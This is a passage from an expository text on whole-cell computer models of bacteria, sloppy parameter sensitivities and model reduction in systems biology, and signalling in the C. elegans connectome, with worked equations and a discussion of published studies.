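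The sub-models share 16 state variables, which together record the complete condition of the simulated cell, including the number of copies of each molecule, the reaction rates, and the cell's mass and shape. At each step, the program divides the shared supplies among the sub-models, runs each one independently for one simulated second, and then updates the variables. This works as long as the processes hardly affect one another within a second. The program repeats the step tens of thousands of times, until the cell divides or the simulation reaches its time limit. Simulating one division took about ten hours on a cluster of 128 processors, according to the review *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. The real bacterium takes about as long to divide.

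The model includes more than 1,900 measured parameters, which Karr and colleagues collected from over 900 publications. Some of the measurements were inconsistent. The reported amount of DNA in a cell, for example, was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. Much of the data came from other species because *M. genitalium* is hard to experiment on. It resists most antibiotics, and nobody has a chemically defined medium to grow it in. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of the model's parameters that come from measurements at under 30 per cent, a figure that probably leaves out values borrowed from other organisms.

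### Training data and new data

Karr and colleagues first checked the model against the data they had used to build it. The 128 normal cells they simulated grew at about the right speed and had about the right chemical composition. Gene activity also correlated fairly well with the measured values (R² = 0.68). This check was useful because 28 sub-models that work separately may fail when they run together, but it doesn't measure predictive power.

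The researchers then compared the model with measurements they had not used to build it. In the simulated cells, over 100 times as much material flowed through glycolysis, the main pathway for breaking down sugar, as through two other pathways, in agreement with earlier experiments. The test of small-molecule concentrations was loose, because it used data from another bacterium, *E. coli*, and allowed differences of up to a factor of ten. Every molecule in one data set and 70 per cent of those in a second fell within that range.

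The most important test of intervention was deleting each gene in turn, which took over 3,000 simulations. Karr and colleagues compared the results with an earlier experiment on living bacteria and found that the model had correctly classified 79 per cent of genes as essential or non-essential. A match this good would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. But most of this bacterium's genes are essential. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* puts the number at 382 out of 525. If that is right, calling every gene essential would be correct 73 per cent of the time.

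The simulations also show how each cell failed, which a list of essential genes does not. Without certain metabolic genes, the cells made no DNA, RNA or protein. Without some others, they grew almost normally at first, then declined as they used up the protein they had started with. In a few cases this took longer than one generation.

### Why the cell cycle keeps time

The best short explanation from the model concerns the length of the cell cycle. The simulated cell first waits while molecules of the protein DnaA gather at the place on the chromosome where copying starts, then copies the chromosome, and finally divides. The length of the first stage varied by 64.3 per cent between cells and that of the second by 38.5 per cent, yet the whole cycle varied by only 9.4 per cent.

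Karr and colleagues traced this to the supply of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. The cell makes nucleotides constantly, so a cell that waits longer before copying its DNA builds up a larger stock. Copying runs fast while the stock lasts, then slows to the rate at which the cell makes new nucleotides. A long first stage therefore leads to a short second one.

A simplified version of the argument needs only a line of algebra. Suppose a cell is born with P nucleotides, makes s more each minute and needs N for a new chromosome. If it starts copying after t₁ minutes, it already has P + st₁. If we ignore the time it takes to use up this stock, the rest of the copying takes

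t₂ = (N − P − st₁) / s

so that

t₁ + t₂ = (N − P) / s

The waiting time t₁ cancels out, so the chromosome is finished when the cell has made enough nucleotides, regardless of when copying began. The equation also gives two predictions that can be worked out without a computer cluster. If a cell waits so long that its stock of nucleotides covers the whole chromosome, any further delay should lengthen the cycle. If the supply of nucleotides is unlimited, the regularity should disappear.

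Karr and colleagues noticed this pattern in the model's output, though they had not programmed it. They then investigated it much as they would have in a living cell, except that they could see every molecule. They measured the stages separately in 128 simulations. The amount of free DnaA at birth explained about half of the variation in the length of the first stage (R² = 0.49), and the rest came from random events during the simulation. The length of the second stage varied with the stock of nucleotides when copying began. They offer the result as a hypothesis about the real bacterium, and R&D World's *Researchers produce first complete computer model of an organism* adds that such findings remain hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

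### Learning from wrong predictions

Karr and colleagues also investigated the model's mistakes. The simulated bacterium could not survive without the gene *lpdA*, but the living strain that lacks it survives, though it grows poorly. They searched the genome for a gene that might take over and found *nox*, whose protein is the most similar to the missing one. The Nox enzyme would need only about 5 per cent of its maximum capacity to account for the observed growth, so this explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

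In 2013 Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues, in *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, applied the same approach to all 86 strains that lacked one gene and still had a measurable growth rate. Simulation and experiment were statistically indistinguishable for 84 per cent of the strains. As they note, however, most of these strains grow as fast as the normal bacterium. Predicting no change in any strain would have been right for 94 per cent of them. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because it covers only strains already known to survive, and the model had to predict survival too. Still, among the surviving strains, the model predicted growth rates less accurately than simply assuming no change.

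The mismatches were more useful than the matches. In three of the strains, a second enzyme could partly make up for the missing one, but nobody had measured how fast that second enzyme works in *M. genitalium*. One strain lacked *thyA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make a building block of DNA. Sanghvi and colleagues calculated which reactions limited growth. Only two limited the damaged strain but not the normal one, and one enzyme, Tdk, carries out both. Tdk makes the same product as the missing enzyme by another route. They then looked for a Tdk speed that would reproduce the damaged strain's growth without slowing the normal strain much. A simpler model of metabolism alone had not identified Tdk.

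The team made all three substitute enzymes in *E. coli*, purified them and measured their speeds. The results agreed with the predictions and differed from the model's original values by factors of between ten and ten thousand, but some predictions were easier to meet than others. For Tdk, the predicted and measured speeds were both 0.215 reactions per second. For Pdp, the predicted range had no upper limit, so the measured speed of 78.1 counted as a success even though the team had used 0.5 in the model. For GlpK, the predicted speed was 0.46 and the measured speed was 0.80. The model forecast growth better with the predicted speed than with the measured one, so something else in that part of the model is probably wrong.

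Sanghvi and colleagues stress that they have only three such cases, but the result for Tdk is impressive because they had inferred the speed of one enzyme from the growth of whole cells, and a test-tube measurement could easily have proved them wrong.

### Designing smaller genomes

A reliable whole-cell model would let an engineer test changes to a genome before making them. In *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* (2020), Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues wrote two search programs for removing genes from *M. genitalium* and simulated about 58,000 reduced genomes. One program removed non-essential genes in groups and produced a genome with 256 of the 401 modelled genes. The other repeatedly combined and altered its best designs, and its final genome had 237 genes after a small repair by hand. A real cell might also need the 124 genes of unknown function, which would bring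 the totals to 380 and 361.

One of their findings resembles the puzzle of the two aerials in Lazebnik's radio. Three of the bacterium's genes import phosphate, and another three import phosphonate, a related compound from which the cell can also get phosphorus. A simulated cell can do without either group, but it dies if it loses one gene from each. Deleting genes one at a time would therefore make all six look dispensable. The two small genomes had kept different groups, so the bacterium may have more than one minimal genome.

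The smaller design also exposed a serious fault in the model. The design lacked every gene for transcription, the process that copies DNA into RNA, and much of the machinery that makes proteins. No bacterium could live like that for long, yet a third of the simulated cells divided. Each simulated cell starts with a stock of RNA and protein, and the program stops at the first division, so some cells could divide using only that initial stock.

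Rees-Garbutt and colleagues say they have no confidence in those deletions, but they think the 141 that the two designs share are worth testing in living cells. Nobody had tested them when the paper was published. Three years later, Georgouli and colleagues still qualified the predicted genome with "if biologically correct".

### A black box made of known parts

People who work with the model can read every number in it and still not see why a simulated cell died. Landon, Chalkley and colleagues (2021) write in *Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output* that the model "has to be treated as a black box". They accept that its local rules are biologically valid, and attribute the difficulty of understanding it to the complex interactions among so many parameters.

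Landon and colleagues trained neural networks to classify the output. They simulated the deletion of each of 359 genes ten times, lost a few runs to crashes, and ended up with 3,411 simulations and about 700 gigabytes of data on metabolism. Of the 645 reactions, 279 changed over time in ways that were hard to summarise. Finding which of these reactions behaved abnormally in which cells meant judging nearly a million curves. They fitted a straight line to each curve in a smaller set of simulations and recorded four numbers, such as the slope and the average error. They labelled a curve "abnormal" if it fell outside the range for undamaged cells, then used these rough labels to train one neural network for each reaction.

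The 267 networks that Landon and colleagues kept reproduced the rough labels with an average accuracy of 93.6 per cent, but the labels themselves contained errors. When the team checked those for ten reactions by eye, between 69.2 and 99.6 per cent were right, depending on the reaction. The method still found real structure. Cells that failed in the same way, for instance by making no protein, had similar sets of abnormal reactions and formed clusters on a plot.

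A few single reactions were almost as informative as the whole set. We can distinguish cells that grew from cells that did not by checking only whether their uptake of riboflavin (vitamin B2) looked normal, with a correlation of 0.95. Riboflavin uptake is therefore a useful indicator of growth, but the correlation doesn't show whether cells stop growing for lack of riboflavin or stop taking it up because they no longer grow. Anyone with the program could find out by blocking the reaction.

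The model does poorly as compression. Georgouli and colleagues describe it as nearly 3,000 pages of code, which at 2,000 characters a page comes to about 48 million bits. Listing which of the 525 genes are essential takes 525 bits, or about 444 if the encoding uses the fact that 73 per cent of them are. Someone who already has the model's predictions needs to record only its mistakes, which takes roughly 390 bits, so the model saves some 54 bits on this list. The same code also produces growth rates, concentrations and much else, so it would be wrong to count its whole length against one list, but its savings across all these outputs would have to exceed about 48 million bits for it to compress the data overall.

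Karr and colleagues call the model a "first draft" and claim that it can predict what is hard to measure and speed up discovery, but they do not promise a short account of the cell. They also expect comparisons between such models and experiments to show how well biologists understand cells. Georgouli and colleagues think the most important contribution of whole-cell models has been to reveal conflicts in published data. In their example, a later model of *E. coli* with over 19,000 parameters showed that the measured speeds of two essential molecular machines were too low for the cell to grow as fast as it does. Conflicts like this are hard to find by reading papers, and another review, *Technologies for whole-cell modeling*, describes the information about a cell as too much for one researcher to understand and integrate easily.

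### A minimal cell in three dimensions

The most detailed simulation so far, described by Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, also tracks where the molecules are. It models JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with 493 genes. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made the bacterium by starting from a synthetic copy of another *Mycoplasma* genome and removing most of what the cell could live without. An earlier paper on its chromosome, *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, states the aim of such work as models that "propagate the state of an entire cell through time", which describes simulation and doesn't include brevity as a goal.

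The new model covers the whole cell cycle of about 105 minutes, including metabolism, the use of genetic information, growth and division. Simulating 50 cells took 15,000 processor hours, with each cell taking four to six days on two graphics processors, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). The model still averages over the motion of atoms and leaves out some interactions between molecules.

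Some of the model's agreement with experiment comes from data used to guide it. Thornburg and colleagues constrained the simulated cell's growth with fluorescence images. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that new data on the symmetry of division and the extent of DNA copying both guided and validated the simulations, so those data are not an independent test. The length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real length on average, and the model also reproduced the lifetimes of RNA molecules and the number of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins.

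The team mainly claims to predict how cells vary. Chemical events in the model happen partly at random, so every simulated cell is different, and the simulations show how unequally two daughter cells may share their mother's molecules. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describes the result as close to a binomial distribution, as if a coin were tossed for each molecule. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, values the model for its breadth, saying it can give "the results of hundreds of experiments simultaneously".

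The simulated timing of DNA copying agrees less well with experiment than the published figures suggest. A growing culture contains more copies of the place where DNA copying starts than of the place where it ends, because many cells are partway through copying. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.28 from the simulated timings and about 1.2 from sequencing. Copying begins at 5 minutes and ends at 50, which gives 1.28 if cells of every age are equally common. In a steadily growing culture, though, newborn cells are twice as common as cells about to divide. Allowing for this over the 105-minute cell cycle gives 2^(45/105), or about 1.35, which is further from the measurement.

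The simulation also lacked a working mechanism for separating the two copies of the chromosome. The team had to pull them apart with an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons, and the model reproduced the length of the cell cycle anyway. To find out what was missing, Maytin and colleagues simplified the model. They replaced metabolism and most other processes with plain growth curves and concentrated on the chromosome and on SMC complexes, which attach to DNA and draw it out into loops. They varied the number of complexes N, the speed v at which each moves along the DNA, and the time τ for which it stays attached. Whether the chromosomes separated depended mostly on a single quantity, where L is the length of the chromosome:

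loop coverage = Nvτ / L

This is roughly the fraction of the chromosome that the complexes pull into loops, and the chromosomes generally separated when it was above 1. In the original simulation, 50 complexes moved at 500 DNA letters per second but stayed attached for only 4 seconds because of how the program scheduled its updates. With L = 543,379, the coverage was 0.18. This calculation explains why the full simulation had needed the artificial force and shows which numbers to change to do without it.

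The rule has exceptions. The chromosomes separated in one run with a coverage of 0.92 and failed to separate in another with 1.29. At a coverage of 1.84, 20 complexes separated the chromosomes in time, but 5 long-lasting ones or 50 slow ones did not. The rule also describes only simulated cells. In the living bacterium, the number of active complexes could be anywhere from about 12 to 50, and measurements of their speed in other species differ by a factor of ten, so nobody yet knows whether its loop coverage is above 1.

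## A cell-signalling model reduced from 48 parameters to one

In the simulated minimal cell, chromosome separation depended mostly on one combination of parameters, loop coverage. Many models in biology have this property. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of metabolism, signalling, cell division and daily rhythms, which had from about ten to more than 200 parameters each. In every model, a few combinations of parameters governed the output, while others could vary widely with almost no effect. Researchers call the combinations that matter *stiff* and the others *sloppy*, and they also call models with this pattern sloppy.

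### Why measuring every parameter is a poor strategy

The standard example is a model that Brown, Hill and colleagues built in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*. It describes how rat tumour cells respond to two hormones. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells multiply, and long exposure to nerve growth factor (NGF) turns them into nerve cells. Both signals pass along a chain of proteins ending in Erk, which is active only briefly after EGF but stays active after NGF. Biologists call the route from EGF to Erk the EGFR pathway, after the receptor that detects EGF.

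The model has 48 parameters, such as reaction rates, and hardly any have been measured precisely. Brown and colleagues therefore adjusted all 48 at once to fit 68 measurements of protein activity. They collected 704 sets of parameters that fitted acceptably and checked how much the predictions varied between sets. Every parameter remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50. But the predictions varied little, even for cells in which a drug had blocked a protein called PI3K, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

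The *Fisher information matrix* shows how this can happen. Let xᵢ be the natural logarithm of the i-th parameter, and let rₘ be the model's m-th prediction divided by the error that one is willing to accept in it. The matrix has a row and a column for each parameter, with entries

gᵢⱼ = Σₘ (∂rₘ/∂xᵢ)(∂rₘ/∂xⱼ)

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in which all the parameters change in fixed proportions. If its eigenvalue is λ, a small step of length d in that direction changes the predictions by d√λ.

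Suppose two rates a and b determine two measurements, r₁ = ln a − ln b and r₂ = 0.1(ln a + ln b). The matrix then has 1.01 on the diagonal and −0.99 off it, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to changes in the ratio of the rates and the smaller to changes in their product. Multiplying a by 1.65 and dividing b by 1.65 shifts the predictions by one unit of acceptable error. Multiplying both by 1.65 shifts them by only a tenth of a unit, and a shift of one unit would require multiplying both by about 150. Someone who fits this model to data will therefore learn the ratio a/b quite well but very little about a or b individually.

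In all but one of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest for the same effect. The other eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly between these two on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the important combinations and the unimportant ones. Most combinations also involved many parameters, so a modeller can't simply pick out the unimportant parameters and delete them. According to *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026), criteria that rely on this matrix alone can misjudge the sloppy directions, because they ignore some of the model's curvature. For the 48-parameter model, though, random sampling of the full range of acceptable fits had shown the same pattern.

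More data of the same kind is of limited help. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that even with 100 data points for every parameter, each accurate to 10 per cent, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than a factor of two.

Measuring the parameters one by one is no better. The prediction of how Erk responds to EGF when PI3K is inactive depends on 24 of the 48 parameters. Experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within 25 per cent to make the prediction about as precise as the joint fit did, and even one such measurement in a living cell would be difficult. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 had been measured.

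Gutenkunst and colleagues advise modellers to care about the quality of their predictions, not of their parameter values. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) accept this advice for forecasting, but point out that if a model's output hardly depends on most of its parameters, reproducing that output gives little evidence for the mechanism those parameters describe.

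Gelens and colleagues compare two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos. A detailed model with 13 parameters could produce a 40-minute cycle with about 85 per cent of the tested combinations of two rates, at which the cell makes and destroys the protein cyclin B. A model with three free parameters, which replaces most of the chemistry with a measured response curve, could do so with only about 2 per cent. The comparison favours the small model because that model uses an extra measurement. Gelens and colleagues reply that the detailed model can't be fitted cleanly to that measurement, since many settings of its 11 internal parameters produce the same curve. That is true of the internal parameters, but the 85 per cent refers to the other two, and matching the measured curve would probably restrict those in the detailed model as well.

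### Following a combination to its limit

If only a few combinations matter, a smaller model that contains just those combinations should do the same job. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2016) explains a procedure for finding such a model, the *manifold boundary approximation method*. The modeller first chooses the *quantities of interest*, which are the predictions the smaller model must reproduce, and how much error to allow in each.

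With three quantities of interest, every setting of the parameters gives three numbers, which one can plot as a point in space. The points for all possible settings form a shape, the *model manifold*. In a sloppy model this shape is long in a few directions and extremely thin in the others, like a ribbon. It also has edges, where some of the parameters have become zero or infinite. Since a very narrow ribbon differs little from its own edge, the edge can replace it, and describing the edge takes one parameter fewer. The method has four steps:

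1. Estimate the parameters, calculate the Fisher information matrix for the quantities of interest, and find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This is the least identifiable combination, the one about which the quantities of interest give the least information.
2. Starting in that direction, follow the straightest possible path across the manifold until the smallest eigenvalue falls almost to zero. The path has then reached an edge.
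3. See which parameters are heading for zero or infinity, and take that limit in the equations.
4. Adjust the remaining parameters so that the smaller model matches the original one's quantities of interest as closely as possible.

The modeller repeats these steps until removing another parameter would cause too much error. The first estimate need not be accurate, because all the parameter sets that fit the data lie close together on the manifold and should lead to the same edges.

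The path can go wrong where the manifold curves sharply. This happened to Transtrum and Qiu three times, and they had to guide the method by hand. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, found suitable edges in many other kinds of model, including artificial neural networks. But Transtrum and Qiu estimate that the method could handle several hundred parameters, which is too few for the whole-cell model of *M. genitalium* or for a large language model, which has billions of weights.

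### An enzyme with three rate constants

An enzyme E binds another molecule S, its substrate, to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and frees the enzyme:

E + S ⇌ C → E + P

Let k₁ be the rate constant for binding, k₂ for falling apart and k₃ for releasing the product. With square brackets for concentrations, the reactions obey

d[S]/dt = −k₁[E][S] + k₂[C]

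d[C]/dt = k₁[E][S] − k₂[C] − k₃[C]

d[P]/dt = k₃[C]

The enzyme survives the reaction, so its free and bound amounts always add up to the initial amount, [E] + [C] = E₀.

Transtrum and Qiu took as their quantities of interest the amount of product at three times. From their starting values, the least identifiable combination involves all three constants: k₁ and k₃ rise while k₂ falls slightly. Along the path the combination becomes simpler, and at the edge k₁ and k₂ go to infinity together while their ratio stays finite. To take this limit, divide the first equation by k₂:

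(1/k₂) d[S]/dt = −(k₁/k₂)[E][S] + [C]

As k₂ grows, the left side shrinks to zero. Writing K for the ratio k₂/k₁ leaves

[C] = [E][S]/K

Then replace [E] with E₀ − [C] and solve for [C]:

[C] = E₀[S]/(K + [S])

The product forms at the rate k₃[C], and therefore

d[P]/dt = k₃E₀[S]/(K + [S])

Michaelis and Menten published this equation in 1913, and it has two constants instead of three. Doubling the substrate nearly doubles the rate when substrate is scarce, but when it is plentiful, almost all the enzyme is bound to substrate and the rate approaches its maximum, k₃E₀. The rate is half its maximum when [S] equals K.

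Michaelis and Menten had to realise that binding and unbinding might be fast enough to stay in balance. The method reaches the same assumption by calculation, although a person still has to recognise the limit and do the algebra. Taking the limit means that the chosen measurements give almost no information about the sizes of k₁ and k₂, provided their ratio is correct, not that k₁ and k₂ are infinite in the real enzyme.

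Other starting values lead to a different edge, where k₂ becomes zero and binding is irreversible. Van Slyke and Cullen proposed this approximation in 1914. If the initial amounts of enzyme and substrate can also vary, two rounds of the method produce the version that Briggs and Haldane derived in 1925. So even this small model has several good simplifications.

### One ratio of time scales

Transtrum and Qiu then reduced the 48-parameter model of growth-factor signalling, asking it to reproduce less and less.

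| What the smaller model must reproduce | Parameters |
|---|---|
| The activity of every protein in the model | 18 |
| The activity of the six proteins in the original experiments | 12 |
| Erk's response to EGF and to NGF | 6 |
| Erk's response to EGF | 4 |
| The general shape of Erk's response to EGF | 2 |
| The same shape, with the speed of the initial rise as the unit of time | 1 |

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) reports that the 12-parameter version fits the same data as the original with 6 differential equations instead of 29. The models in the last two rows are somewhat less accurate, reproducing the rise and fall of Erk but not its exact curve.

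Erk's response to EGF is an example of *adaptation*, in which a steady stimulus produces a strong response that fades although the stimulus continues. The two-parameter model is

d[Erk]/dt = θ₁[EGF] − B[Erk]

dB/dt = θ₂[Erk]

where B is a brake on Erk. EGF activates Erk, active Erk builds up the brake, and the brake then switches Erk off. (In the cell, B corresponds to the activity of a protein called P90Rsk.) The parameter θ₁ sets the speed of the initial rise, and θ₂ sets how quickly the brake builds up. The one number that remains, τ, compares the time for recovery with the time for the rise:

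τ = θ₁/√θ₂

For the rat cells, θ₁ is about 1.558 and θ₂ about 0.977, so τ is about 1.6. A system with a larger τ responds more strongly and takes longer to recover.

### Which changes would alter the response

Transtrum and Qiu can trace τ back through every step to the original parameters. A curve-fitting program could also summarise Erk's response in one or two numbers, but without any reference to proteins. In Transtrum and Qiu's formulas, θ₂ is proportional to the amount of P90Rsk. θ₁ is proportional to the amount of Mek, the protein that activates Erk, and inversely proportional to the square of the amount of PP2A, an enzyme that switches such proteins off.

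According to these formulas, doubling Mek should double τ to about 3.2, and doubling PP2A should cut it to about 0.4. Doubling Mek while quadrupling P90Rsk should leave τ unchanged. PI3K does not appear in the formulas, so changing its amount should have little effect on the shape of the response to EGF.

These forecasts concern only proportional changes, so they can be made without knowing any rate constants. Calculating τ is much harder, because the formulas contain 20 constants and the amounts of six proteins. If each of these values had an independent error of 10 per cent, τ would be uncertain by about 50 per cent. Measuring τ from a curve of Erk's activity is far easier.

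But different networks can produce the same curve. Adaptation also occurs in *feed-forward* networks, where the stimulus builds up the brake directly instead of through the response. Transtrum and Qiu also reduced a small feed-forward model to a single τ, and found that the chosen measurements could not distinguish it from a feedback network. Weakening the link from the response to the brake would raise τ in the feedback network, but the feed-forward network has no such link. The two machines that add modulo 113 differed in the same way. The reduction can predict the effect of such a change only because it starts from a model of the right network.

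The 2016 paper includes no experiments on living cells to test such forecasts, and it doesn't establish how far from the starting values the reduced models hold. Whittaker, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ion channel model reduction using manifold boundaries*, tested reduced models on new data. They started with a 15-parameter model of hERG, a potassium channel that helps heart cells reset after each beat, and removed up to eight parameters. They fitted the smaller models to recordings of the current during one sequence of voltages, then predicted the current in the same cell during other sequences, including the voltage patterns of normal and abnormal heartbeats.

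The predictions were nearly as good as the full model's, although the two smallest models underestimated some brief currents. The clearest failure was in how the channel closes at higher voltages. Real channels close at two speeds, but the smaller models could produce only one. Whittaker and colleagues traced most of this error to the fourth reduction, which had made one of the closing rates independent of voltage.

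### The reduction depends on the question

The second closing speed makes little difference to predictions about heartbeats, but a researcher who studies how the channel closes would need it. Any reduced model is suited only to certain questions. The number τ compresses one curve, Erk's response to a steady dose of EGF, and contains no information about NGF or the other proteins. In terms of minimum description length, the data D are only that curve, so τ does not describe the whole signalling network in one forty-eighth of the space.

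*The supremum principle selects simple, transferable models* (Petrie, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an epidemic. A standard model has one parameter for how fast people catch the disease and another for how fast they recover. At the start hardly anyone has recovered, so a model with only the infection rate fits the data. Near the end hardly anyone is left to infect, so a model with only the recovery rate fits. Each model compresses the data from its own period well, but neither can predict the middle of the epidemic. Petrie and colleagues recommend the simplest model that includes both as special cases. They applied this rule to a 14-parameter model of Wnt signalling, which controls cell division. Three parameters were enough to reproduce a lasting rise in one protein and nine to reproduce its oscillations, while a model that covered both needed ten.

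New experiments can also make discarded details matter again. Some researchers had argued that sloppiness shows only that nobody has done the right experiments. One group searched through more than 160,000 possible experiments on the EGFR pathway and picked five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10 per cent.

White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, simulated these five experiments. In place of the real cell, they used a 70-parameter model that replaces each Michaelis-Menten equation with the full binding and release reactions. They chose its parameters so that the Michaelis-Menten equation would be wrong by at most 10 per cent for any single reaction.

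The 48-parameter model had fitted the original laboratory data well, but it could not fit the simulated results of the five new experiments. With 7,000 data points, an adequate model should have a total squared error of about 7,000 in units of the measurement noise, but the error of the best fit never fell below 96,000. White and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 60 parameters to explain these results. The fit determined the 48 parameters to within about 40 per cent, compared with a factor of 50 or more originally. But the model's errors were now 3.7 times as large as the noise, and its predictions were too uncertain to be useful, covering almost the whole possible range.

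The second case used real data from the intestines of irradiated mice. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fit 19 experiments reasonably well. It also explained why cell survival after a large and a small dose depends on which comes first. White and colleagues then searched 21,870 possible experiments for those that would best determine the parameters, and added nine of them along with seven repeats. The estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the noise, and the refitted model no longer predicted that the order of the doses matters.

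White and colleagues suggest that many biological systems are themselves sloppy, whatever model is used. In a large volume of gas, the details that thermodynamics leaves out are far less important than those it includes. In a cell, the most important detail a model leaves out may be only slightly less important than the least important one it includes, so a new set of experiments can easily expose the omission. They call this a hypothesis, and two cases, one of them simulated, are not enough to establish it.

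*Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), which concerns a model of an electrical generator, makes the related criticism that the boundary method's geometry doesn't explain why a reduction holds or when it will fail. Even an explanation of this kind may not be enough. Biochemists know the condition under which the Michaelis-Menten equation is accurate for a single reaction, but in the simulated EGFR experiments the network model failed even though every reaction met that condition.

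## Wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

A connectome records which neurons act on which, but the strengths of those connections are usually as poorly known as the reaction rates in Brown and colleagues' rat cells. The first animal with a mapped nervous system was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Eileen Southgate, J. N. Thomson and Sydney Brenner published its connectome in 1986, in a 340-page paper, after about a decade of tracing neurons by hand through electron-microscope images.

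The worm has roughly 10,000 synapses. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that excites or inhibits the next. The wiring diagram also includes gap junctions, through which current flows directly from cell to cell. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the reconstruction left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, and earlier attempts at a full diagram filled it by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others.

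### What the worm's map leaves out

The connectome was part of an ambitious plan to relate the worm's genes, nervous system and behaviour. As Jain and Lichtman (2026) recount in *From Pixels to Minds*, the plan led to major discoveries, including some about the natural cell death that Lazebnik studied, but a synthesis of all three has been elusive. A shortage of maps does not explain this, since another team finished eight more worm connectomes in 2021.

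A circuit of three neurons shows one difficulty. Suppose that A connects to B directly and also through C. If each w stands for the effect of one neuron on the next, and the effects simply add up, then the total effect of A on B is

w(A→B) + w(A→C) × w(C→B)

The wiring diagram shows only that none of the three numbers is zero. If they are 2, 1 and −3, the total is 2 + 1 × (−3) = −1, so A inhibits B even though its direct synapse excites B. If the last number is −1 instead, the total is +1 and A excites B. A synapse count gives a rough idea of the size of each number, but often not its sign.

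*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists other things that a wiring diagram omits. The worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit another neuron, AIY, with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also signals with a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule. Substances called neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and leave others idle, as they do in the nerve cells that control a crab's stomach, so a single wiring diagram can contain several working circuits. Neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no synapses with.

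Jain and Lichtman mention such omissions too, but they attribute the lack of a synthesis mainly to complexity. Over millions of years, evolution has turned accidental mutations into ingenious tweaks and clumsy fixes, and they think this makes a simple explanation hard to find by hand. More measurements would solve the problem if biologists lacked only the strengths and signs of connections. But if the worm has no short explanation, a biologist with every measurement would be no better off than someone who can read every weight of a neural network.

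### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how stimulating one neuron affects the activity of others, which the anatomy does not show. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when their calcium level rises, as it does during activity. Every 30 seconds they aimed a spot of light the size of one neuron at a different cell and filmed the other neurons in the head. The worms were awake but immobilized. Using 113 worms, the researchers measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head.

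In 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. A separate test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably failed to respond. Many pairs passed neither test, so the true number of working connections is probably higher. Of the connections that passed the first test, 11 per cent were inhibitory. This figure is probably also too low, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

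Many neuron pairs with a direct synapse were reliably unresponsive. Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues built a simulation that included every route. They took connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses. Over all pairs, however, R² was below zero, which means that assigning every pair the average response would have produced smaller errors than the simulation's predictions.

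The researchers then adjusted the strength and sign of each wired connection to fit the measured responses, without adding any new connections. The predictions matched the measurements better, but still poorly. Unknown strengths and signs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions that may also be wrong.

To test for signalling outside synapses, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other modulators. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, but still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses.

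The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted no response in the neurons URX, ADL and AWB when RID became active. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These three neurons have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. Signals between the candidate pairs travelled about as fast as those between other neurons, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust the worm's general state.

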